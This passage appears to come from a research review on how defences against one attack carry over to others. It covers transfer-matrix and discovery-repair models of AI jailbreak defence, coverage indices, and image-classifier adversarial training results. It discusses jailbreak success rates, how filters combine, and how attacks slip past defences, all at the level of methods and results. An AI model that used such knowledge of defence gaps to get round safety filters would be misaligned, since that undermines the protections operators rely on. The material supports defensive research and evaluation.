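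Returns diminish in this model only because coverage has a ceiling. Without the ceiling, doubling the budget would always double the coverage. Transfer only affects how soon the defender reaches the ceiling, and more transfer brings it sooner. With the hub matrix, the first unit of budget stops every attack, so the second adds nothing.

The proposition therefore probably does not explain real plateaus. In the model, returns fall once the defender has fully covered some intent, but developers complain of plateaus while attacks of every kind still get through. A more likely cause is that a filter improves less from the hundredth training example against an attack than from the tenth. The coverage formula excludes this because it makes coverage proportional to effort up to the ceiling. The advice about mechanisms that generalise is sensible, but it amounts to looking for compositions with high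 outgoing transfer, and the proposition does not show that any exist.

### Reading the matrix from an experiment

When a defender prepares only for attack t and then faces attack s, the transfer ratio equals T(t→s)/T(t→t) until coverage of t reaches 1 and overstates transfer after that, as in the earlier cipher example. Experimenters can check how close coverage of t is to 1, and they can repeat the experiment with different amounts of training. If the formula is right, plotting coverage of s against coverage of t gives a straight line through the origin, with the transfer ratio as its slope, until coverage of t reaches 1. For example, if coverage of t goes from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 while coverage of s goes from 0.15 to 0.30 to 0.45, the ratio is 0.5 throughout, and it is reasonable to treat it as a property of the two attacks. If coverage of s went from 0.05 to 0.15 to 0.60 instead, no single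 pair of entries could describe the result.

A transfer ratio cannot be used directly as an entry, because nobody knows how much training makes up one unit of effort. Defining the unit separately for each attack, as the least effort that would cover that attack completely, avoids this problem. Every diagonal entry is then 1, every other entry is a transfer ratio, and the outgoing transfer of t is 1 plus its transfer ratios to all the other attacks. If a defence built on one attack has transfer ratios of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 to three others, its outgoing transfer is 1.9. Dividing by the four attacks gives 0.475, the average coverage across all four when the original attack is first fully covered.

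Outgoing transfer is much easier to measure than incoming transfer. Testing one defence on many attacks fills a whole row of the matrix, while filling a column requires a separate defence against every attack on the list. Most experiments, including that of Peng and colleagues, already test one defence on many attacks.

Self-coverage and a cap on total transfer leave two difficulties. Covering one attack completely may take ten times as much money or computing time as covering another, and a budget has to account for this difference. The average also depends on which attacks the experimenters include. For example, a benchmark with five kinds of cipher and one kind of role-play makes a defence against ciphers look like a hub.

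### What the formula leaves out

The matrix has no negative entries, so it leaves out defences that make another attack easier. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such harm by applying two defences in succession to six open models with roughly one to eight billion parameters. In 57 of 144 ordered combinations, the later defence achieved its own aim but weakened the protection from the earlier one. Adversarial training applied after a method for reducing stereotypes undid 30% to 72% of the fairness gain in each of the six models.

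Other effects varied from model to model. A method for making a model forget private data undid 70% of an earlier safety gain in the smaller Gemma model, but added 31% to the gain in the larger one. The order of the defences also mattered. On the smaller Llama model, one privacy defence undid 31% of the gain from earlier safety training, while the same safety training, applied second, slightly increased the privacy gain. Meng and colleagues tested defences against different risks (unsafe answers, leaks of private data and stereotypes), so their results are not entries for pairs of attack skills. They also trained each combination only once, so the count of 57 might change with another run.

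If negative entries occur between attack skills, self-coverage no longer guarantees anything. Suppose there are two skills, and a unit of effort on either yields a coverage of 1 for that skill and −0.5 for the other. With one unit of effort, the defender does best by splitting it evenly, which gives each skill a coverage of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, below the self-coverage bound of 0.5. If the negative entries were −1 instead, the same split would give each skill a coverage of 0, even though α is 1.

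The formula adds up coverage, which is the best possible case for two filters that each inspect every request, because it assumes that they never catch the same attempt. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested such combinations against five attacks on two older chatbots, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured the average percentage fall in the attacks' success rates. A filter that looks for improbable text cut success rates by 19.2%, and the small classifier PromptGuard cut them by 54.0%. The two together cut them by 69.6%, close to the sum of 73.2%. LlamaGuard and WildGuard, which check the chatbot's answers, cut success rates by 67.0% and 70.8% alone and by 83.7% together. These two evidently catch many of the same attempts, since their separate figures add up to more than 100%.

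Defences that modify the prompt interact less predictably. Luo and Han tested two of them, SR and ICD, which achieved 18.1% and 12.1% alone. Together they achieved 21.9% when SR was applied first and 30.5% when ICD was applied first. No transfer matrix can reproduce this difference, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Luo and Han point out that changing the prompt also changes what later stages receive, so two settings that do poorly on their own may work well together. Their figures concern different defences rather than effort on different attack skills, and an average over five attacks can hide what happens to each one. Still, the results give little reason to assume that protection is additive.

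To find such interactions, researchers have to test defences both separately and together. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed defences one at a time, mostly from simple stand-in programs that echoed the prompt. Removing defences only one at a time cannot separate interactions from additive effects. With ten attack skills, checking for interactions would require 45 defences beyond those in the matrix, one for each pair of skills, and more if the order of training matters.

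## Two other ways to model protection against related attacks

The transfer matrix of Wu and colleagues describes a defence at a single moment, and their defender can work on defending against any attack on the list. Real defenders mostly defend against the attacks they have found. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model this process round by round and ask how long it takes until no attack works. A much simpler approach, the Defense Coverage Index, counts the attacks on a list that a defence handles well enough. Both treat an attack as either covered or open, whereas the matrix allows partial coverage.

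### Discovery, repair and retention

In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attack is one specific input, such as a prompt, a whole conversation, or a prompt together with the documents and tools that the chatbot can use. Two wordings of the same role-play are therefore two attacks. The attack surface is the set of all attacks that the system's current features allow. In each round, testers report some of the open attacks, and developers update the defence before the next round. The basic result needs three conditions:

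- **Discovery.** Every open attack has at least a fixed chance ε of turning up in the next round, whatever happened before.
- **Repair.** The developers close every reported attack by the next round.
- **Retention.** An attack that the defence covers stays covered.

An attack stays open only if every round misses it, so the probability that it is still open after t rounds is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. For a surface of N attacks, the probability that at least one is open is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. This bound shrinks to zero as t grows, so the defence eventually covers the whole surface with probability 1, and the expected number of rounds needed is at most N/ε. The testers may change their methods or favour some attacks over others, as long as every open attack has at least probability ε of being found in each round. This condition is demanding, and Majumdar and Chavan point out that an automated tool can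 produce a wide variety of attacks without meeting it.

### Patch regions

In the model so far, each repair closes only the reported attack. Majumdar and Chavan then introduce patch regions, which are sets of attacks that a single repair closes completely. Every attack must belong to at least one region, and regions may overlap. For example, all requests written in a Caesar cipher might form one region and all role-play requests another. A role-play request written in a Caesar cipher would belong to both, and repairing either region would close it.

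Let ηᵢ be the minimum chance per round of finding an open attack in region i, for as long as the region contains one. According to their Theorem 5, the expected number of rounds until the defence covers all m regions is

E[T] ≤ 1/η₁ + 1/η₂ + … + 1/ηₘ

The proof applies the earlier argument to regions instead of single attacks. One discovery closes a region and retention keeps it closed, so region i is still open after t rounds with probability at most (1 − ηᵢ)ᵗ. Any attack that is still open lies in an open region, so the probability that the work is unfinished is at most the sum of these probabilities. Summing the probability of unfinished work over all rounds gives the expected time, and each region adds to the bound a geometric series that sums to 1/ηᵢ. Intuitively, closing region i takes at most 1/ηᵢ rounds on average, and the work is finished once the last region closes, which takes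 no longer than all the waiting times added together.

The size of a region does not appear in the formula. A region that testers hit once in a thousand rounds adds the same amount to the limit whether it contains a million attacks or one.

Majumdar and Chavan work out the benefit of regions for a simple case in which each round draws one attack at random, including attacks already covered. Suppose there are 100 attacks and each repair covers one. When k attacks are open, a draw finds one of them with probability k/100, so the average wait is 100/k rounds. Full coverage then takes

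100 · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519 rounds

If the attacks instead fall into ten separate regions of ten, and each repair closes a whole region, it takes

10 · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 rounds

Without regions, the last few attacks take up much of the time. The first 50 take about 69 rounds in total, while the last one takes 100.

Theorem 5 gives a limit of 100 rounds for the ten regions, since each has an η of 0.1. This is more than three times the true value. A draw that misses one region always hits another, but the formula adds up the waiting times as if the testers had to look for one region at a time. The proof also allows a tighter limit of about 32, which comes from capping its bound on the chance that the work is unfinished at 1 in every round before adding up.

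### Repairs that do not close a whole region

A repair may also fail. In a relaxed version of the theorem, a repair clears its region with probability at least rᵢ, and ηᵢ · rᵢ replaces ηᵢ. If each repair in the ten-region example has a one-half chance of failing, full coverage takes about 59 rounds instead of 29. Each region must have a real chance of repair every time testers find it. An average success rate of one half is not enough, because a team that can always repair five of the regions and never the other five also has that average but would never reach full coverage.

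Partial repairs take far more time. Suppose each repair closes the reported attack and eight of the other nine in its region, so that testers have to find the last one separately. Covering all 100 attacks then takes about 300 rounds. The defence covers most attacks early on, but the last ten each have only a 1% chance of turning up in any round. The defender therefore saves less than half of the time that complete repairs would save, so most of the benefit in the example depends on assuming that a repair closes its region completely.

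### Attack surfaces that grow

New features make new attacks possible. For example, a chatbot that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that would not fit in shorter ones. Majumdar and Chavan model this as an attack surface that grows without limit and prove that the defence still eventually covers every attack, provided that each attack has some fixed chance of discovery from the moment it becomes possible.

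Even so, the system may never be free of open attacks. Suppose one new attack becomes possible every round, and testers find each open attack with a probability of 0.1 per round. An attack then stays open for ten rounds on average. At the start of a typical round, the newest attack is open, the one before it is still open with probability 0.9, the one before that with probability 0.81, and so on, which adds up to an average of ten open attacks. A finite surface has a last repair, after which no attack is open, but a surface that grows endlessly may never reach that point.

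Majumdar and Chavan use the same idea to reconcile their results with a 2026 proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every possible attack. Their defence changes from round to round. Although each version misses at least one attack, no attack escapes all later versions.

### Comparison with the transfer matrix

A matrix can represent the ten separate regions, with an entry of 1 between any two attacks in the same region and 0 everywhere else. One unit of effort then covers ten attacks, so ten units cover all 100. The process takes 29 rounds because 19 of the draws land in regions that are already closed. The matrix doesn't model this search, since Wu and colleagues assume that the defender knows every attack from the start.

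The matrix can also represent weak protection, such as a coverage of 0.4. Majumdar and Chavan allow for systems whose responses vary between tries, but they count an attack as covered only if its chance of success falls below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 5%, a repair that cuts a related attack's success rate from 80% to 30% counts as no protection.

Nobody exploits the open attacks while the defender is still searching, so the theorems give the time to full coverage and not the harm done before then. Majumdar and Chavan bring in an attacker only in a separate game about a single vulnerability, which has no patch regions. It is a Stackelberg game, meaning that one side commits itself first and the other responds. The defender pays for a rate of discovery m and a rate of repair after a break-in μ, and the attacker then decides how much effort to put into searching. The attacker gives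 up if

m · μ ≥ v · r / c

where v is what a working attack is worth per unit of time, r is how quickly a unit of effort finds one, and c is what that effort costs. Faster repair can therefore make up for slower discovery. A repair that closed a whole region would presumably also discourage attackers from looking for variants, but neither part of the paper models this.

### Whether earlier protection lasts

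All the coverage results depend on retention, and even rare losses matter. Suppose each closed region in the earlier example has a 1% chance of reopening in every round, perhaps because developers keep updating the model for other reasons. In the long run, an average of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%, of the regions are open at any moment, however long the testers continue.

Majumdar and Chavan warn that later changes, such as further fine-tuning (additional training for a particular purpose), can weaken earlier protection. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls it "model safety regression" when an update to a model weakens a safety property that a later system relies on. For example, fine-tuning for one narrow task may change which requests the model refuses in other areas.

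*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) found direct evidence of such losses in image classifiers trained on one attack after another. With ordinary training, the classifiers consistently lost protection against earlier attacks, regardless of the length or order of the sequence. A special training method reduced the loss but gave somewhat less protection against the newest attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also treats forgetting as an important problem for defenders who update a classifier whenever a new attack appears.

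The evidence from language models is less direct. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) reports an automated search for jailbreaks in four generations of Google's open Gemma models. The search had a success rate of 19.0% on Gemma 2, 33.7% on Gemma 3 and 12.3% on Gemma 4. With only three runs per model, these figures show at most the direction of change. Attacks that produced harmful content in one generation did so in another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If this holds in both directions, most of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 failed on the older Gemma 2, which could not happen under retention. But some may have failed by chance, and a new generation is a much bigger change than a repair to a filter.

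Majumdar and Chavan propose that developers test each new filter against a growing list of known attacks and a list of harmless prompts before releasing it. Developers would release the filter only if it blocked all the attacks and, to avoid over-refusal, none of the harmless prompts. Majumdar and Chavan built a small version of this check in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, using attacks from the open-source testing tool garak.

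Such a test can only confirm that the filter still blocks the recorded attacks. Showing that it still covers a whole patch region would require defining the region and giving an argument that applies to every attack in it. Systems that respond differently each time also need repeated tests, because an attack with a success rate of 5% will fail a single test 95% of the time.

### The Defense Coverage Index

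The Defense Coverage Index (DCI) involves no search, repairs or budget. Researchers proposed it as a way to compare defences for multimodal models, which process images or sound as well as text. For a defence d and a list of attacks A, it is

DCI(d, A) = number of attacks in A that d handles ÷ number of attacks in A

A defence handles an attack if its results meet thresholds that the researchers set in advance, for example for the attack success rate. If a defender built a separate defence for each of ten attacks, and each handled only its own attack, each defence would score 1/10. The researchers use this as a baseline and regard any higher score as faster progress than building defences one by one.

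In one of their experiments, the attacker added noise to an image so that MiniGPT-4, an older open model, would answer harmful requests. The researchers used four noise levels and counted each as a separate attack. A defence counted as handling an attack if it reduced the attack's success rate to less than 5%. The table gives the success rates with some of the defences. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression simplify the image to remove noise. The output filter is a second language model that checks the answer.

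| Defence | Noise 16 | Noise 32 | Noise 64 | Noise 255 | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 47.5% | 85% | – |
| Bit-depth reduction | 70% | 62.5% | 52.5% | 85% | 0 |
| JPEG compression | 22.5% | 25% | 35% | 32.5% | 0 |
| Output filter | 2.5% | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 0.50 |
| Output filter and JPEG | 2.5% | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.75 |

The combination of filter and JPEG handles three of the four attacks, so its DCI is 3/4 = 0.75. JPEG compression alone and bit-depth reduction both score 0, although coverage averaged over the four noise levels is 0.56 with JPEG and 0.03 with bit-depth reduction. The scores don't reflect this difference because the threshold counts every attack success rate of 5% or more as a complete failure.

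Small differences near the threshold have the opposite effect. The experiment used 40 harmful requests, so 5% is two successful attacks and 2.5% is one. If the rule had been "at most 5%" instead of "less than 5%", the output filter would have scored 1.00 with or without JPEG.

A threshold can also be too easy to meet. In another experiment, the attacker altered images and captions so that a model would mismatch them, and the researchers required an accuracy above 50% after the defence. JPEG compression combined with a grammar checker got the maximum score of 1.00, but its accuracy was 52% against the strongest attack, compared with 78% without an attack.

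Thresholds do have practical advantages. An operator who cannot tolerate an attack success rate above 5% has little use for a defence that leaves it at 25%, especially if attackers can try many times. Thresholds can also account for false alarms. One filter against prompt injection stopped every attack in a test with text messages, but it also flagged 69% of harmless messages, and the researchers gave it a DCI of 0.

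The index resembles outgoing transfer divided by the number of attacks, except that it first rounds each coverage to 0 or 1. It depends just as heavily on which attacks are listed. Since the four attacks in the table are a single attack at different noise levels, the score of 0.75 is evidence only of protection against close variants. The index also does not distinguish attacks the developers used to build the defence from attacks they left out.

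## Image classifiers trained against one distortion and tested on others

Image classifiers are convenient for measuring how far protection carries over, because a program can produce any attack to order and set its exact size. In 2019, Kang and colleagues published the first large grid of such measurements. Earlier studies had tried each attack at a single size, on smaller pictures. Kang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested it against 32 attacks, made from five kinds of distortion at six or seven sizes each:

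- L∞ attacks may change every pixel value, but none by more than ε.
- L2 attacks have a limit on the square root of the summed squared changes, so they can change some pixels a lot if they leave most of the others nearly alone.
- L1 attacks have a limit on the sum of the changes, which favours concentrating them on a few pixels even more.
- JPEG attacks change the numbers that the JPEG format stores in place of pixels, none of them by more than ε.
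- Elastic attacks shift pixels around smoothly, as if someone had stretched the picture.

Each row of the grid is a classifier trained against one distortion up to some maximum size, and each column is one of 32 attacks. A row gives one classifier's accuracy against every attack, much like a row of the transfer matrix. A column compares all the classifiers against the same attack.

Training against elastic attacks of size 4 and above generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of those sizes but lowered it against all the other attacks. L2 training transferred better. Compared with L∞ training of similar strength, it gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all others. This result counted against common practice, since most researchers trained and tested against L∞ attacks.

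### Why one attack size can mislead

An ε of 8 means eight steps of brightness for an L∞ attack and a certain amount of stretching for an elastic one, and there is no natural way to convert between the two. Kang and colleagues therefore chose a range of sizes for each distortion. At the smallest size, a classifier trained against the distortion had to be about as accurate on undistorted pictures as an ordinary classifier. The largest size had to reduce accuracy substantially or change the pictures enough to confuse people.

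To show why the range of attack sizes matters, they deleted the small sizes of the L1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large sizes of the L∞ and L2 attacks. In this reduced grid, training against other distortions seemed to give almost no protection against elastic attacks, but the full grid shows that it works well against weak ones. It is just as easy to overestimate protection by testing only small attacks. In a follow-up, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) plotted the accuracy of an L2-trained classifier under elastic attacks of increasing size. The classifier seemed to defend well against the small attacks, but the large ones got through.

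The follow-up also introduced a score, UAR, that combines six sizes of an attack:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies at the six sizes ÷ sum of the best accuracies that training on the attack itself achieves)

A score of 100 means that a classifier does as well as one given the best specialised training. With elastic training at sizes 2, 4 and 8, the score against elastic attacks rose from 68 to 81 to 91, while the score against L∞ attacks fell from 37 to 36 to 31. An undefended classifier scored only 7.3 against L∞ attacks, so stronger elastic training removed only some of the protection that weaker elastic training had given.

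### How the strength of training changes the transfer ratio

The follow-up lists the best accuracies used in the formula, so one can convert the scores back into average accuracies and then into coverage. The table does this for L∞ training, counting every wrong label as a successful attack. The ratios come from unrounded coverages.

| Maximum ε in L∞ training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Coverage of L∞ | Coverage of L2 | Transfer ratio |
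|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 0.25 | 0.28 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 85.5% | 0.33 | 0.36 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 1.04 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Up to an ε of 4, L∞ training protects against L2 attacks at least as well as against L∞ attacks. Beyond that, protection against L2 attacks shrinks, and it has fallen by more than half by the last row, so no single pair of matrix entries can describe how well protection from L∞ training carries over to L2 attacks.

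The coverage formula of the 2026 game fits surprisingly well when classifiers are trained against L2 attacks and tested on L∞ attacks. For L2 training at six sizes, the transfer ratio stays between 0.80 and 0.87, while coverage of L2 attacks more than doubles, from 0.24 to 0.53.

Kang and colleagues suggest that L∞ training at large sizes fits the classifier too closely to L∞ distortions. Some of the loss may instead come from lower accuracy on ordinary pictures, since a classifier that mislabels more pictures without an attack also mislabels more under a weak one. Lower accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifier with the strongest L2 training was only 68.3% accurate on ordinary pictures and still had a coverage of 0.53 against L2 attacks.

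The same pattern appeared with six attacks that the follow-up reserved for testing: L1, JPEG, elastic, simulated fog, simulated snow and a striped noise called Gabor noise. An undefended classifier had an average UAR of 14.0 against them. L∞ training raised the average to a peak of 42.3 at an ε of 4, but it fell to 31.8 by an ε of 32. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks would have chosen an ε of 16, well above the ε of 4 that worked best on these six. L2 training reached an average of 50.7 and improved the score against all of them except fog.

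Training on two distortions at once hardly helped. Joint L∞ and L2 training used twice as much computation as L2 training but raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. Joint training on L∞ and elastic attacks could be worse than elastic training alone. At L∞ size 8 and elastic size 4, the joint classifier scored 35 against L∞ attacks and 65 against elastic ones, compared with 36 and 81 for a classifier trained only on elastic attacks of size 4. Imperfect training may partly explain this, although the two goals provably conflict for some pairs of distortions.

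### Self-coverage and catastrophic overfitting

In these experiments, training on a distortion nearly always protected against that same distortion, and the exceptions were at the largest sizes. Against the largest JPEG attack, the best specialised training reached 1.1% accuracy, about the same as random guessing among 100 classes. This failure matters little if the attack also makes the picture unrecognisable to people.

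A more serious failure can occur at ordinary distortion sizes when the training attack is too weak. The fast gradient sign method, the L∞ attack that needs the least computation, takes one step. It calculates for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the classifier's error, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction. A many-step attack takes smaller steps, recalculates the directions after each one and cuts back any change that exceeds ε, so it searches much more thoroughly within the same limit.

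Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained classifiers with different versions of the one-step attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They tested the classifiers with a 50-step attack that restarted ten times from random points. In both training and testing, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255 brightness steps.

| Attack used in training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under the 50-step attack |
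|---|---|---|
| One step of ε from the original picture | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| One step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the failure in the first and fifth rows, which happens suddenly. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under a ten-step attack collapsed at around the thirteenth pass through the training data, while accuracy under the one-step attack jumped. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) reports the same pattern for two one-step training methods; one failed after about 30 passes and the other after about 180.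 A developer who checked progress only with the training attack would therefore see an apparent improvement just as the defence stopped working.

Wong and colleagues suspect that the classifier overfits to a narrow set of changes. In both versions that failed, every pixel ends up exactly ε away from its original value. One version takes a step of ε from the original picture. The other takes a step of 2ε from a random start, which always reaches or passes the limit, and the program then cuts the change back to ε. With a step of 1.25ε from a random start, about three eighths of the pixels stop short of the limit, so the classifier also trains on smaller changes. However, the early-stopping row shows that training only on the largest changes did give real protection for a while.

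Whether this counts as a failure of self-coverage depends on how the attack is defined. Self-coverage holds throughout for "one step of the fast gradient sign method" but falls to zero for "any change of at most ε". The broader definition is the relevant one for a defender because an attacker can take more than one step. It is therefore reasonable to assume a positive α only if the training attack is strong enough to represent the others within the same limit. Kang and colleagues trained with at least ten steps, which helps explain why their classifiers resisted the distortions they were trained on.

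One-step training remains attractive because it is fast, taking about 12 minutes in these experiments compared with 69 for seven-step training. A random start and a moderate step size make it nearly as good, but the developer still needs to test the model against a many-step attack to check that the training worked.

### Training on perceptual distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train against every change that a person would not notice, rather than add more distortions to the training. They could not ask a person about each picture, so they used a neural network as a stand-in. They measured the distance between an original picture and its altered version by the difference in the network's internal activations. When online workers judged whether two briefly shown pictures were the same, this distance correlated at 0.94 with how noticeable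 the attacks were.

The worker study also helped Laidlaw and colleagues compare different kinds of distortion, because they could choose sizes that were about equally noticeable. The table gives the accuracies they reported, in per cent, on 100 ImageNet classes. "Spatial" is a warping attack similar to the elastic one, and the last column gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly under all five attacks.

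| Trained on | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| L∞ | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 |
| L2 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 |
| JPEG | 13.7 | 1.8 | 74.8 | 0.3 | 21.0 | 0.1 |
| Spatial | 2.6 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 65.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Recolouring | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0.0 |
| Perceptual distance | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 |

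The undefended classifier was wrong almost every time, so each accuracy is close to a coverage. Every distortion has solid self-coverage, between 0.41 and 0.75, but transfer between distortions is very uneven and far from symmetric. The transfer ratio is 1.12 from L2 to L∞ but 0.07 from L∞ to L2. An argument for the 2026 game's limit on incoming transfer therefore fails for these distortions if it assumes that transfer is symmetric.

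L2 training comes close to being a hub. Its transfer ratios to all five distortions, including 1 for itself, add up to an outgoing transfer of about 4.8, compared with 2.0 for L∞ and 1.0 for recolouring. This total somewhat overstates L2 training's advantage. L2 attacks were the strongest of the five for a given level of noticeability, so L2 training's self-coverage was low, and dividing by that low number raises its ratios to the other distortions. Average coverage across the five distortions is a fairer comparison, and L2 training still leads with 0.39, ahead of L∞ with 0.22 and recolouring with 0.14. These results also cover only one size per attack, so the earlier warning applies.

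Training on perceptual distance did best overall, without using any of the five attacks. In the last column, where the attacker can choose the best distortion for each picture, it reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training. On CIFAR-10, a version of it even did better against spatial attacks than training on those attacks did, at 64.5% compared with 53.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that equally noticeable attacks have very different L∞ or L2 sizes but similar perceptual distances. One moderate limit on perceptual distance therefore covers all of them, whereas an L2 limit wide enough to cover them would ruin the classifier.

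The method lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 89.1% to 72.6%. It also gave very little protection against the strongest attack on perceptual distance itself, under which accuracy was 2.4%. That attack searches more carefully than the fast version used in training and finds altered pictures that lie outside all five of the other distortions. The defence therefore protected far better against related attacks than against the attack it was built on, so its transfer ratio would be enormous but not very informative.

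### Later benchmarks

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues added eighteen test attacks in a 2023 revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The main score is the average accuracy against eight attacks: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor noise, pixelation, and overlays that look like wood grain, coloured polygons or a faulty screen. Defenders may not train on any of these eight.

On the full ImageNet, an undefended ResNet-50 scored 1.6%. L∞ training raised this to 10.0% and L2 training to 13.9%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 76.1% to about 55%. The L∞-trained classifier was 38.9% accurate against L∞ attacks half the size of those used in its training, so its average transfer ratio to the eight test attacks was about 0.2. Neither kind of training gave good results, though L2 training again did better, as it had in the first grid four years earlier.

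Perceptual training also gained much less on these attacks than the doubling seen in the original experiments. On a 100-class version of the benchmark, it scored 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best classifier trained on L∞ or L2 attacks. Adding a penalty for variation in the classifier's high-level features raised the score to 29.5%. This is still progress, but the smaller gains suggest that the original five attacks happened to suit the method.

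DINOv2, which owes much to large-scale pretraining on unlabelled images, had the best score in the main comparison, at 27.7%. A ConvNeXt-V2 model scored 19.2% even though L∞ attacks defeated it every time, so its protection cannot have come from L∞ robustness. On CIFAR-10, mixing other images into the training images raised the score of an L∞-trained classifier from 37.3% to 45.1%, but the same mixing without L∞ training reached only 15.0%. Broad training thus seems to protect against unseen distortions independently of adversarial training, and the two can be combined for more protection.

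*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examined this influence on a larger scale. The researchers took 40 pretrained classifiers and trained each further against L∞ attacks, using every combination of six sets of pictures, two training objectives and three training procedures, which produced 1,440 trained classifiers. They tested each one on ordinary pictures, on L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and on common corruptions such as blur and snow. Convolutional networks, an older design that processes a picture in small patches, often did best if they had first trained on a large labelled collection. This was surprising because interest had shifted to newer designs. A transfer ratio may therefore depend on the classifier's earlier training as well as on the two attacks. However, the researchers compared accuracies, and a classifier can score well under an unseen attack just because it labels ordinary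 pictures better.

*Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one classifier and reports better resistance to unseen changes than earlier forms of adversarial training. The test used corruptions, such as altered brightness or frosted-glass blur, that no attacker had optimised against the classifier. Kaufmann and colleagues found that optimisation makes a large difference. Performance on random corruptions correlated with performance on unoptimised versions of their attacks, but results on the optimised versions were more like those for L∞ and L2 attacks. Resistance to corruptions such as bad weather or a dirty lens is useful, but it is weak evidence that a classifier will resist optimised attacks.

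## When robustness to one distortion costs robustness to another

Better training might have repaired some of the loss that Kang and colleagues saw when they trained classifiers on L∞ and elastic attacks together. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that in some cases no training can repair such a loss. Their proof uses an invented classification task simple enough to analyse completely.

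### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each input in the task belongs to class +1 or class −1, with equal probability, and consists of d + 1 numbers, called features. The strong feature x₀ equals the class label with probability p₀, which is at least one half, and the opposite label otherwise. Each of the other d features is weak and follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean η times the label, where η = α/√d for some positive constant α. A single weak feature barely helps tell the classes apart, but the sum of many is informative because their random variations largely cancel out.

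Suppose p₀ is 0.95, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η is 0.02. A model that uses only the sign of x₀ is right 95% of the time. A model that adds up the weak features gets an average sum of 200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attacker who may change every feature by up to 0.04 can lower the strong feature only from 1 to 0.96. But the same change to all 10,000 weak features lowers their sum by 400, from 200 to −200. An L1 attacker, whose changes may total 2, can use the whole amount to move the strong feature from 1 to −1. Using it on the weak features instead would lower their sum only from 200 to 198.

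| Model relies on | No attack | L∞ attack, up to 0.04 per feature | L1 attack, up to 2 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

### The conflict theorem

One might hope that a cleverer model could combine the two kinds of feature and resist both attacks. Theorem 1 rules this out. Let R∞ be a classifier's error rate when an L∞ attacker may change each feature by up to 2η, and R₁ its error rate when an L1 attacker's changes may total up to 2. Then for every classifier on this task

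½ (R∞ + R₁) ≥ ½

A classifier that always answers +1 has an error rate of one half under both attacks, and no classifier has a lower average error rate across the two. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of distortions mutually exclusive.

The proof compares two attacked inputs. The L∞ attacker takes an input of class +1 and subtracts 2η from each weak feature. The weak features then match those of class −1, while the strong feature still points to +1. The L1 attacker takes an input of class −1 and reverses its strong feature, so this input also has the weak features of class −1 and a strong feature that points to +1. The two attacked inputs follow the same distribution but have different true labels, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

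Let p be the probability that the classifier outputs +1 when the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1, and q the probability that it outputs +1 when these directions are reversed. Its accuracy is ½(1 + p − q) under the L∞ attack and ½(1 + q − p) under the L1 attack. These two accuracies add up to 1 for any classifier. An attacker who chooses the best change for each input does at least as well as these fixed attacks, so the error rates cannot be lower.

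The theorem holds for any amount of training data or computing time and for any type of model. It still allows excellent protection against either attack alone.

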